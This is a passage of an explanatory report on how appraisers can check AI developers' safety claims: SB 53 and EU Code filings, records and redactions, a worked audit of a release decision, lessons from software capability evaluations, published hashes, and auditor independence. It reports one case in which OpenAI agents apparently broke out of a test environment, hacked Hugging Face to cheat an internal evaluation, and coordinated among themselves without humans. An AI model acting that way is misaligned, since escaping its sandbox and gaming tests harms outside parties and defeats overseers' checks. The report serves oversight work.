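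Outside review is still not routine. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, and he thinks it should next time. The August report is therefore best treated as a self-report, however well METR's earlier work reflects on the company's openness.

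### What California receives

California's SB 53 requires one public and one confidential set of documents. The public set consists of the framework and a transparency report for each new model. According to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It must publish this summary before or when it deploys the model.

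SB 53 allows a developer to include its transparency report in its system card and does not require it to attach logs or minutes. For testing and outside evaluation, the report therefore verifies little more than an ordinary system card does. Its main advantage is the threat of a penalty. The requirement covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company's transparency reports do not cover all its releases.

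Readers also have to check which framework a developer means. In December 2025 Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may differ from what the law requires. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later was in the voluntary policy. A statement that Anthropic "complies with its framework" could be true of only one of the two documents, and presumably Anthropic can be fined only for violating the compliance framework.

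The confidential filings cover internal use, which is otherwise the least visible practice in the table. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this requirement among the late changes to the bill. Those changes removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

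Such a summary verifies what the developer told California on a certain date, but not that monitoring was running or that staff responded to it. An appraiser should still ask the developer for its copies, because the confidentiality rule stops the public from getting them from the state but doesn't stop the developer from sharing them. The appraiser can then compare each summary with the system card from the same month to see whether the developer gave the state a more pessimistic account than it gave the public.

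Records on internal use would have to show whether a developer had properly put its safeguards in place, a question raised by a case from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, and that OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through messaging boards without human involvement. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

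The experts could raise the doubt but not resolve it. An appraiser inside the company could ask for the date each safeguard began operating, the list of internal systems that could reach the models, and the alerts from the days of the break-out. The alerts would be especially useful. If monitoring was running and produced no alerts, the safeguard existed but failed. A gap in the monitoring log would suggest that monitoring wasn't running.

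### Incidents and complaints that never reach a filing

OpenAI did not have to report the hack under SB 53. California said the hack did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

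The lack of a report to California is therefore very weak evidence that a developer had no incidents. An appraiser should ask for the whole incident register, including near misses and cases that staff decided not to report, with the reason for each decision. The reporting threshold may change, because in September Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on expanding incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

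For incidents that do qualify, the important record is the one that shows when staff first knew. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the EU Code allows two days after a company becomes aware of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A developer can meet any of these deadlines by being slow to decide that it has "discovered" something, so the first alert or worried message is a more reliable starting point than the date on the incident form.

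The public will see very little of the information California receives about incidents. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but it will anonymise and combine the details, so readers will not be able to use the report to judge a particular company.

SB 53 requires large developers to offer whistleblowers an anonymous internal channel, send a monthly update to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An appraiser can ask for the updates and board papers, with identifying details removed, to see whether anyone investigated the reports, which the policy alone can't show.

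The protections are narrow, however, and cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left the protections weaker than they appear. "Illusion" goes a little too far, since other employees keep their general right under California law to report violations. But an engineer who finds a problem outside their own job would have good reason to ask a lawyer before reporting it.

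An empty complaints register may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusts the reporting channel. Former employees are the best people to ask, provided their exit contracts allow them to talk. The appraiser should advertise a private address where they can make contact, because asking the company for the names of people who complained would defeat the purpose of an anonymous channel.

### The model report in the European Union

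Signatories to the EU Code must provide more detail than California requires. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the Code that covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's risk process applies at every major deployment decision, including a significant update to an existing model.

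The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe how it ran its evaluations and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If outside evaluators took part, it must provide their reports, and if none did, it must justify their absence.

Two of these items, the evaluators' own reports and the samples, are records of work. The reports are direct evidence of outside testing, unlike a paragraph in a system card. The samples let the AI Office see what the model was asked and how it answered, so an expert can tell whether a supposedly hard test was trivial, but they are too few to check a score. If a model gave dangerous help in 5% of attempts, five random samples would have a 77% chance of containing no example of it.

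The rest of the report is the developer's own account. The explanation of how the developer reached the decision is an affirmation, much like the corresponding passage in a system card, and the AI Office would need minutes or a signed decision to verify it. The AI Office can now request these records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power to demand the records behind a summary.

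Outsiders will rarely see a full Model Report, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can still ask whether a developer submitted its report on time and attached outside evaluators' reports, and neither answer would reveal anything sensitive.

### What can be public

Developers have some good reasons to withhold records. Details of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Test questions about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves, and publishing the rules of a misuse filter shows people how to get around it. Training methods are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

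They also point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break in. Several of the people making this argument work for organisations that would carry out AI audits, so they have an interest in it, but it is correct. Security and trade secrets are reasons not to publish a record, but seldom reasons to withhold it from one person who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

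For each practice, a developer could publish a good deal without touching the sensitive part:

| Practice | The developer can publish | Only an assessor under confidentiality should see |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Names, dates and scores of the tests, and the version tested | Weapons-related questions and the model's raw answers |
| Outside testing before release | Who tested, for how long, with what access, and who could veto publication | The unredacted report |
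| Misuse safeguards | What the safeguards should block, and how often attacks succeed | Filter rules, and attacks that still work |
| Release decisions | Who decides, on what date, and whether anyone dissented | Minutes and supporting papers |
| Internal use of models | When internal use began, which safeguards were on, how many exemptions staff received | Usage logs and details of the monitoring |
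| Protection of model weights | The security standard, and the date of the last outside test | Access lists and the weaknesses found |
| Incident handling | Number and type of incidents, time taken to notice and to fix them | Flaws not yet repaired, and the names of those affected |
| Whistleblower protection | The policy, contract terms, number of reports and their outcomes | Case files |

Liability can also discourage companies from keeping written records of safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death lawsuits against leading AI companies have multiplied. In such a case, a tester's dated message warning about the model before launch could be very useful to the family's lawyers. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that staff raise concerns by phone, or that minutes record only decisions.

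SB 53 does not let developers redact material because they fear being sued. It allows redaction only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. An appraiser can sympathise with a developer whose lawyers advised it to write little down, but should not credit it for records it chose not to keep.

When a developer removes text from a document, readers need to know whether the missing text mattered. California requires the developer to describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full version for five years, so an appraiser can later ask to see the text. A reviewer with access to the full version can check sooner. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them. METR also had an unredacted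 version of the report it assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had cut five passages from that report before publishing it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than trusting four companies about what they removed.

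Developers withhold more information by leaving it out of their reports than by redacting it, so a report with no redactions can hold back more than one with several. The automated-research section of Anthropic's February report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. Yet the section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey and its monitoring results, and METR did not examine whether leaving this out was appropriate. Appraisers should therefore list the evidence behind each claim and check where it can be found, even when a report has no visible redactions.

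When a record is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read it on site, or that an AI system could summarise material the developer cannot share directly. Reading the record on site is better where possible, because a summary might omit an odd detail that an appraiser would have noticed.

### One release decision from start to finish

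Suppose a developer launches a model on 20 May and says, "Our safety group reviewed the test results before launch." This statement is typical of system cards, and it would be true even if one member only glanced at a slide that morning. After discussion, the developer agrees to the stricter claim that the group saw the complete results of the tests in the framework, for the version released, before anyone approved the launch.

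The appraiser begins with the test plan, dated 2 April, which lists twelve biological and cyber tests and the score on each that would count as dangerous. Because the plan came before the tests, the developer can't have set those scores after seeing the results, or quietly dropped a test that went badly. The appraiser doesn't yet have evidence that the tests took place.

The raw logs, from 3 to 9 May, remove that doubt. They should also show which version of the model the developer tested. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so the tested version may not be the one that customers use. The appraiser compares a digital fingerprint in the logs, a short code calculated from the model's file, with that of the released model. If anyone has altered the file, the codes will differ. Here they match for ten tests, but the other two, both cyber tests, used a version from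 a week earlier.

The appraiser can also use the logs to recalculate the scores and compare them with the summary sent to the safety group. An honest summary can still be wrong, as Anthropic's account of its survey was.

The group's minutes, dated 14 May, are direct evidence of the review and show that the results went beyond the testing team. Five of seven members attended, and the summary is attached. One member asked why two tests had used an older version, and the group requested a rerun. A line reading "results noted" would have shown little more than that the item was on the agenda. The question about the older version is far better evidence, because someone who had not read the results could hardly have asked it.

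The next document is the decision, which the chief executive signed on 18 May. It refers to the group's meeting and makes the launch conditional on the rerun. The date confirms that the group met before the decision. If the chief executive had signed on 12 May, the group would have been reviewing a decision already made, although the original claim would still have been literally true.

The signature also shows who had the final say, which is often unclear from developers' public documents. A group can review a launch carefully without having the power to stop it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives, and it recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal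 auditors.

Last, the appraiser privately interviews the member who asked about the two tests. The appraiser asks her when the results arrived, what answer she got, and what score would have led her to oppose the launch. She says she had the papers for three days and would have objected if either cyber score had exceeded the limit in the plan. Her answers make it much less likely that the meeting was a formality. She also says she never saw the results of the rerun.

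The appraiser checks the logs again and finds that the rerun finished on 19 May, with both scores below the danger line. So the developer met the condition in the signed decision, but did not fulfil the claim as agreed, because the group reviewed complete results on the released version for only ten tests. For the other two, it reviewed results from an older version. Under SCAMPI's ratings this is probably "largely implemented". The developer could publish these facts about the twelve tests without revealing any secrets.

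None of these records shows that the group could have stopped the launch. To establish that, the appraiser would look for an earlier model that the group delayed or sent back. A group that has approved every model may have reviewed only models that deserved approval, or it may not be free to refuse. The developer may also have chosen to show its best-documented launch, and somebody could have written the 14 May minutes in June.

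## Checking that documents are genuine, representative and informative

An appraiser with a complete file on one launch still has to ask whether the records are genuine, whether they resemble the records the appraiser hasn't seen, and whether they would look different if the safety practice did not work.

### Humphrey's trail argument

An early worry about rating software contractors was that they would tailor their answers to inflate their ratings. Humphrey replied in 1992 that evaluators considered questionnaire scores but also looked for the records that real work produces, such as minutes from the board that approves software changes. A contractor without such records would have to invent them all and make them consistent. Humphrey concluded that a contractor's best strategy was to actually improve its process.

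Humphrey's argument holds only if faking a convincing trail of documents takes about as much effort as doing the work itself, and if evaluators look closely enough to reject a fake that took less. He called less competent organisations "incapable" of imitating the trail, but anyone can write some minutes in a weekend.

*Conducting Software Capability Evaluations* (Fife, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1994), a guide for teams visiting missile-defence contractors, shows how evaluators tried to check documents. Each contractor described six to nine projects and the team chose three, preferably ones still under way, because people forget how they ran old projects. The team asked for documents before the visit, on arrival and again during the interviews. Contractors could prepare more easily for the first two requests than for the third. For example, if a manager mentioned a change board in an interview,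 the team could ask for its minutes, and one member logged whether they arrived. Every conclusion needed support from a document or a second interviewee.

*Selecting a Software Capability Evaluation for Weapons Acquisition* (Raguindin, 1994) reports on two Air Force competitions in which evaluators made 14 site visits. About 60% of contractors had rated themselves at Level 3, but the evaluators put about 20% there. The contractors' assessment teams and the evaluators had often looked at different projects and interpreted the criteria differently, so the gap doesn't show that anyone faked a record.

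### The critics of 1991

Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, examined the statistical reliability of the grades and concluded that the Department of Defense should abandon the system rather than repair it. Part of their statistical objection, which Raguindin quotes, is that a contractor had to pass a separate short test for each level, so errors compounded. If each test correctly passes a deserving contractor nine times in ten, a contractor that deserves Level 5 will pass all four of its tests only about two times in three.

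Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, answered that the Software Engineering Institute told evaluators not to base their recommendations on the grades. The reply was fair about the institute's instructions but weaker about what buyers did. Under the missile-defence guide, a Level 1 contractor should rank below a Level 3 one, and Raguindin notes complaints that some government bodies were demanding a minimum level. By 1993 the institute had replaced the single score with a list of strengths and weaknesses for each area of practice, so the critics largely won that point.

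Bollinger and McGowan argued that the grade was unreliable even when everyone was honest, but they did not show that contractors could fake the trail. Looking back in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (2009), they still called 85 yes-or-no answers "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could keep a company from bidding. They viewed CMMI much more favorably, describing it as a collection of reasonable practices that were necessary but not sufficient for important software.

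The institute also published its evaluation method in 1993. Until then only people who had taken its training knew the details, and contractors with millions of dollars at stake objected to the secrecy. Publication was fairer, but it also let contractors learn what to prepare. An AI appraiser can avoid most of this problem by publishing the practices and rating rules but not disclosing which records it will ask for.

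### How contractors got round the trail

By 2000 the tricks were well known. Some of the contractors O'Connell describes supplied too much detail rather than too little. Either tactic can work because a visiting team has only a few days.

Koch (2004), in *Bursting the CMM Hype*, collected worse stories from appraisers. One recalled an executive asking in a meeting some ten years earlier, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. Careful records can't prevent an undeserved rating if the appraiser has agreed not to read them, which is one reason assessors' conflicts of interest matter so much.

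Other companies claimed a level without hiring an appraiser. In 2003 an offshore supplier told a Chicago company that it was at Level 4, although nobody had assessed it. The managing director of an Indian software firm told Koch that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof.

Exaggeration was more common than outright lying. Every services company that Koch interviewed said its rating covered the whole company, although appraisers had examined only 10% to 30% of its projects. The companies argued that Level 3 and above require a common process, so if the sampled projects follow it well, the others should too. But some Indian suppliers were hiring 50 or 60 developers a week, and a new developer may never have heard of the process. An AI developer makes the same argument if it says it "applies its framework to all models" on the evidence of one well-documented launch.

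David Constant, a lead appraiser, found that managers at one company had told all the developers what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee just before they spoke. He also thought the company would easily have earned its level without the coaching. An appraiser who discovers a trick should therefore look harder, but shouldn't assume that the practice is missing.

Humphrey sounded less confident by then. He told Koch that when a lot of money depends on a simple number, "someone's going to cheat", and that buyers had to learn to ask the right questions. Still, none of these cases involves a contractor that forged a full paper trail and fooled a careful team. The contractors bribed the reader, hid the weak projects or relied on nobody asking. Koch would not have heard about a successful forgery, so we can't tell from his article how rare they were.

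### Signs of trouble, and how to check

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wrote the documents for the assessor | The files first appear shortly before the visit, and no earlier message mentions them | Version history |
| The developer shows only its best work | It offers records for some models and has reasons for leaving out the rest | The assessor chooses from a complete list |
| The records are out of date | They name staff who have left, or models no longer in use | An unannounced request for this week's record |
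| The record is true but the routine is empty | Every meeting has the same wording, and no decision ever changes | Comparison with system logs |
| Managers have coached the staff | Different people use the same phrases | Separate interviews, with names given at short notice |

Version history shows when a file began and who changed it. A real test plan usually grows over several weeks as people correct one another, while a plan written for a visit may appear complete in a single evening. A sudden appearance can also have an innocent explanation, such as someone pasting in text from another program. The appraiser should look at the file in the system where staff wrote it, because an exported copy loses most of its history. Campo (2012) explains in *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* that in software appraisal, a document created after the examination begins cannot be the only artifact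 showing that a practice exists. The rule still allows a document created the week before to be the only artifact, so the appraiser should check the history as well.

Unannounced requests test whether a record is in daily use, because a record used every day is easy to produce. An appraiser visiting a developer might ask to see the register entries for exemptions from internal safeguards that managers granted last week. Someone who uses the register can open it in a minute or two. If staff say they will send it in a few days, the appraiser should note the delay and check the file's history when it arrives.

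Empty routines are harder to detect because nothing in the record is false. An executive writing in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, described reviewing sample documents from a supplier that advertised its Level 5 rating. The documents included use cases, which are meant to describe what people will do with the software, but each one only described creating, reading, updating or deleting some item. The executive thought the use cases may have satisfied the model's requirements but contained nothing about the system's value to its users. The supplier responded to the criticism by repeating that it was at Level 5.

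System logs can expose the same problem at an AI developer. Suppose a safety group meets every Monday to review alerts about internal use of models, and its minutes always read "no concerns". That could be accurate in a quiet month. But if the monitoring log shows that nobody opened any of the 400 alerts the system sent, the review was worthless even though the minutes are genuine.

Interviews help most when the appraiser asks two people separately about the same event, particularly a disagreement. Coached staff can recite the release procedure, but they are less likely to have rehearsed who wanted to delay a particular launch, what the objection was, and how the argument ended.

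### How the sampling rules tightened

Checking each document does little good if the organisation decides which documents the appraiser sees. The 2001 version of SCAMPI said only that appraisals would typically cover at least two examples of a process, and told team leaders to choose a valid sample. Moore and Hayes observed in *Building a Credible SCAMPI Appraisal Representative Sample* that teams usually examined no more than four projects, however large the organisation. In the worst case described in Ask the CMMI Appraiser's *CMMI V2.0 Random Sample Generation* (2021), an appraiser judged a unit of 50,000 people on one project with a staff of four, and left out planning, requirements and measurement.

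Version 1.2, from 2006, made organisations report what share of their people and projects the appraisal covered. They also had to identify differences that might affect how people worked, such as location or type of customer. An organisation with more than three projects had to supply three examples of each project practice. Campo shows that the number of projects per appraisal then spiked at exactly three, as organisations treated the minimum as the target.

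The next version, in 2011, replaced the fixed number with a formula. The organisation first sorted its projects into groups that worked in similar ways, and then applied this to each group, with a minimum of one:

projects to examine = (number of groups × projects in this group) ÷ all projects

Campo's example is an invented company with 149 projects in five groups. The largest group has 75 projects, so the formula gives 5 × 75 ÷ 149, or about 2.5, which rounds up to three. The second largest supplies two and the others one each, making eight in all.

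The formula spreads the sample across different kinds of work but hardly increases its size. The total sample is roughly equal to the number of groups, however many projects there are. If the invented company had 1,490 projects in the same proportions, it would still show eight. In real appraisals, Campo found no significant relationship between an organisation's size and the number of projects examined. The organisation could also still help to pick the projects within each group, so it might offer the best three from a group of 75.

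### Random selection in the current method

Under a policy in effect since January 2019, a computer system run by the CMMI Institute randomly selects the sample for every benchmark appraisal, the full examination of an organisation (CMMI Institute, *CMMI Appraisal*, 2025). Ask the CMMI Appraiser explains that the organisation must submit all its projects, and the system picks some of them and then the areas of practice to examine in each. No single project has to cover every area of practice, so a company can't put all its effort into one showpiece.

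This is a large improvement, but the sample can still be chosen selectively, because the lead appraiser can reject the first two samples, though not the third. Suppose one in five of a large organisation's projects has poor records and each sample contains five projects. A single sample would miss all the poor ones about 33% of the time. With three samples, the chance that at least one misses them is about 70%. The appraiser makes the choice, but the organisation is the appraiser's customer. Requiring a published reason for each rejection would help.

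Staff also get notice of the selection. The team leader requests it between 35 and 60 days before the examination, and CMMI Institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023) says the leader must accept it at least 30 days before. Staff on the chosen projects therefore have a month to tidy their files. Later "sustainment" appraisals draw only on projects from the earlier benchmark, so staff know well in advance which projects might be selected.

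A sample is only as good as the list it is drawn from. CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020) reports that reviewers had repeatedly seen submissions that mislabelled which projects could supply evidence for which practices. Under the previous rules, the Institute had complained that a growing number of appraisers were in effect marking whole areas "not applicable". One excuse for leaving out requirements work was that the customer supplied the requirements.

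An AI developer releases few enough models that an appraiser can usually examine them all. Random selection is more useful for items that number in the hundreds, such as alerts, access requests and exemptions. The appraiser should choose these items during the visit, from a list taken directly from the system that produces them rather than from a table staff have prepared. To check that the list of models is complete, the appraiser can compare it with what customers can buy and, for models only staff use, with the developer's computing records.

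### When a model can write the minutes

Humphrey's forger needed to know what a change board's minutes look like and needed people to write months of them without contradictions. Software had already begun to help with the first task. SAE International's *Program Facilitates CMMI Appraisals* describes a program that suggests which artifacts each practice requires, copies entries between areas that need similar evidence, and lists questions to ask interviewees. The program was meant for honest preparation, but it would have been just as useful to someone inventing all the evidence.

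Language models also make the second part easy. A developer could ask one for a year of weekly minutes, with consistent names, a few absences and a plausible disagreement, and have them the same afternoon. One person might now manage a forgery that once required several employees, any of whom might have told someone. Humphrey's argument is therefore much weaker for documents that consist only of text.

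Looking for machine-written text will not solve this. Staff at AI developers probably use models to draft minutes of real meetings, so a document's style is weak evidence of whether the meeting happened.

Models also make checking easier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that models can now inspect the prompts, tests and traces in coding evaluations in much greater depth, and can find flaws that were previously impractical to look for. An appraiser could have a model compare thousands of messages, calendar entries and log lines for contradictions. This should catch careless forgers, but a careful forger can run the same check first and correct any contradictions it finds.

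Records remain hard to fake only when they depend on something the forger does not control. An outside tester has its own copy of its report, and a cloud provider has its own invoices for computing time, so a developer would need an accomplice at another company to falsify either. If the developer runs its own data centres, there are no outside invoices to check. The appraiser also needs to find out who can edit a log, even if ordinary staff cannot.

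Test results are easier to check than minutes, because the appraiser can ask the developer to rerun the test on the saved model. The new scores should be close to the originals, allowing for some randomness in the model's answers. Invented scores would be unlikely to match, since the forger would have had to guess them. A successful rerun shows that the reported score is about right, but not that anyone had seen it before the launch.

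So an appraiser should now give less weight to the minutes of a meeting than Humphrey would have, and more to the records around it. For the launch on 20 May, the test logs and the fingerprint of the released model are better evidence than a well-written account of the discussion. A member's question about two outdated tests is still good evidence if the logs show that those tests used an older version, and if she can explain the question in private.

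### What a published hash proves

To guard against suspicion that it backdated its records, a developer can publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. Hashes can also show whether the released model is the one that was tested.

Suppose the safety group finishes its minutes on 14 May. The developer runs the file through a standard hash function and posts the resulting 64-character string somewhere it cannot later edit, such as a public timestamping service. The string reveals nothing useful about a long document. For a short one, such as a form that says either "approved" or "rejected", the developer should add random characters before hashing it, or outsiders could hash both versions and see which one matches.

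In October the developer gives the minutes to an appraiser, who runs the same function on them. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same code, so if the codes match, this exact file existed by 14 May.

A matching hash does not show that the minutes are true or that they were the only version. A false document also has a valid hash, and a developer could write one set of minutes in which the group approves the launch and another in which it objects, publish both hashes, and later produce whichever set is more convenient. To prevent this, the developer should publish one numbered hash per meeting, and the appraiser should ask for the file behind every number. For logs, each day's file can include the previous day's hash, so deleting a day's file would break the sequence.

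Hashes are most useful for documents that commit the developer to something before it knows the result. If a developer publishes the hash of a test plan before testing, others can later verify that it set its danger thresholds before it saw the scores. Hashes are less useful for minutes, which the developer could falsify before hashing, but it would have to decide what to falsify before it knew what anyone would ask. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets, so developers have little excuse for not doing it.

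### Whether good practice predicts good results

Even genuine and representative records show only that an organisation does what it says, and this doesn't matter unless its practices improve results.

*Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) is the best test of this for a single software practice. Over two years, assessors used ISO/IEC 15504, the standard that grew out of the SPICE project, to rate how well 56 projects around the world analysed requirements (worked out what the software had to do). Questionnaires covered how the projects performed, including whether they kept to budget and how productive their staff were.

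In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, projects with better requirements analysis were more productive. El Emam and Birk call the relationship strong and think it arose because teams had less work to redo. They found no link with the other performance measures, and none at all in smaller organisations. Either the standard measures small organisations badly, or formal analysis matters less when everyone works in the same room.

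One positive result among several measures and two sizes of organisation is encouraging but not conclusive. The study also can't rule out that well-run projects have time for both good analysis and productive work, without one causing the other.

El Emam and Birk studied one practice because overall ratings can flatter themselves. Suppose a rating adds up the scores for *k* practices. If *a* is the average correlation between a practice and performance, and *b* is the average correlation between one practice and another, the rating's correlation with performance is

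*r* = *ka* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*b*)

With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.3, a single practice has a correlation of 0.20 with performance, while a rating built from ten such practices reaches 0.33. The gain comes from combining the practices, not from any one of them predicting better, so the rating is adequate for a buyer who only wants to choose a supplier but little help to anyone who wants to know which practices to insist on.

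Evidence about the quality of the software itself is less favourable. Koch reports that Reasoning, a company that inspects code, examined 89 applications and found no difference in defects, on average, between companies that claimed a CMM level and those that did not. Level 5 companies had the highest defect rates. When Reasoning sent the code back for repair, however, only the companies claiming a level improved it. The companies had reported their own levels, so some of the Level 5 claims may have been false. But the improvement after repair makes some sense, since a disciplined process should help most once a team knows what is wrong.

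Leading AI developers have well over 50 staff, but productivity is a different outcome from safety, and nobody can count catastrophes the way Reasoning counted defects. Researchers could still study smaller failures by comparing developers whose testing has passed an outside check with those whose testing has not, to see which more often learn after release that a model can do something dangerous their tests missed.

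## Choosing assessors: independence and agreement

The person who reads the logs, chooses the samples and holds the interviews may have reasons to go easy on the developer. An assessor is independent if they have no financial, organisational or personal ties to the organisation they are assessing. Almost everyone qualified to assess AI developers has some ties, so readers need to know which ones exist. Most importantly, they need to know who employs the assessor, who pays for the work, who selects the assessor, and who decides what the assessor may see.

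### Who controls the assessor

| Assessor | Employer | Who pays | Who selects | Who gives access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, which usually shows it more than it shows anyone else |
| Paid outside evaluator | A separate company or non-profit | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a contract |
| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | The government | The developer, unless a law compels it |
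| Unpaid public grader | A non-profit, or nobody | Donors, or nobody | The grader | Nobody, so the grader uses published material and survey answers |

Some companies keep their internal auditors separate from the teams that build products. Brundage and colleagues think this is useful but not enough to give outsiders credible assurance, because the auditors still work for the company they are judging.

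A paid evaluator has a separate employer but may depend on the developer in every other way. Most developers negotiate a confidential contract with each evaluator, and some do not name the evaluator. A developer can therefore look for an evaluator who will accept a narrow scope, and readers will not know how many others refused.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for information. METR relied on Anthropic for private material when it reviewed the company's risk report, and still criticised the company. But any evaluator in that position knows that the developer could respond to a harsh report by not letting it write another.

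Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, but a government that wants the developer to build data centres in its country may not want an embarrassing report. Public graders have the fewest ties to developers but also the least access. They can have commitments of their own, so they aren't necessarily neutral. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns on AI risk while grading the companies.

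Personal ties are harder to avoid in AI than in most fields, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for AI developers and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. There are not many more than five leading AI developers, and an evaluator paid equally by five clients would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

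### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence that such ties change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

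| | Usual scheme (240 plants) | New scheme (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |

Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The rules barred these colleges from auditing the plants in the study, so they had no business to win by being lenient. Near the end of the second year, they also took measurements at some plants in the usual scheme, where the auditors did not expect them.

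Under the usual scheme, the auditors' reports were mostly useless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Plants paid less for an audit than it cost to take the samples, so many auditors probably didn't take them all.

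Across all the pollutants, auditors in the usual scheme falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut that by about 80% but did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the new scheme's results were not just due to honest auditors being more likely to volunteer for it. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both schemes at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. A given firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new scheme.

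Plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual scheme account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

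Sending more inspectors did less than improving the audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the researchers' funder, gives preliminary results from a related experiment in which retired officials raised the average number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations, but it imposed few additional costly penalties and pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was about half that from better audits, so more inspections may have helped a little.

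### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant can still bribe auditors who get a higher fee if nobody checks their work. Even when someone does check, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient if plants choose them. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

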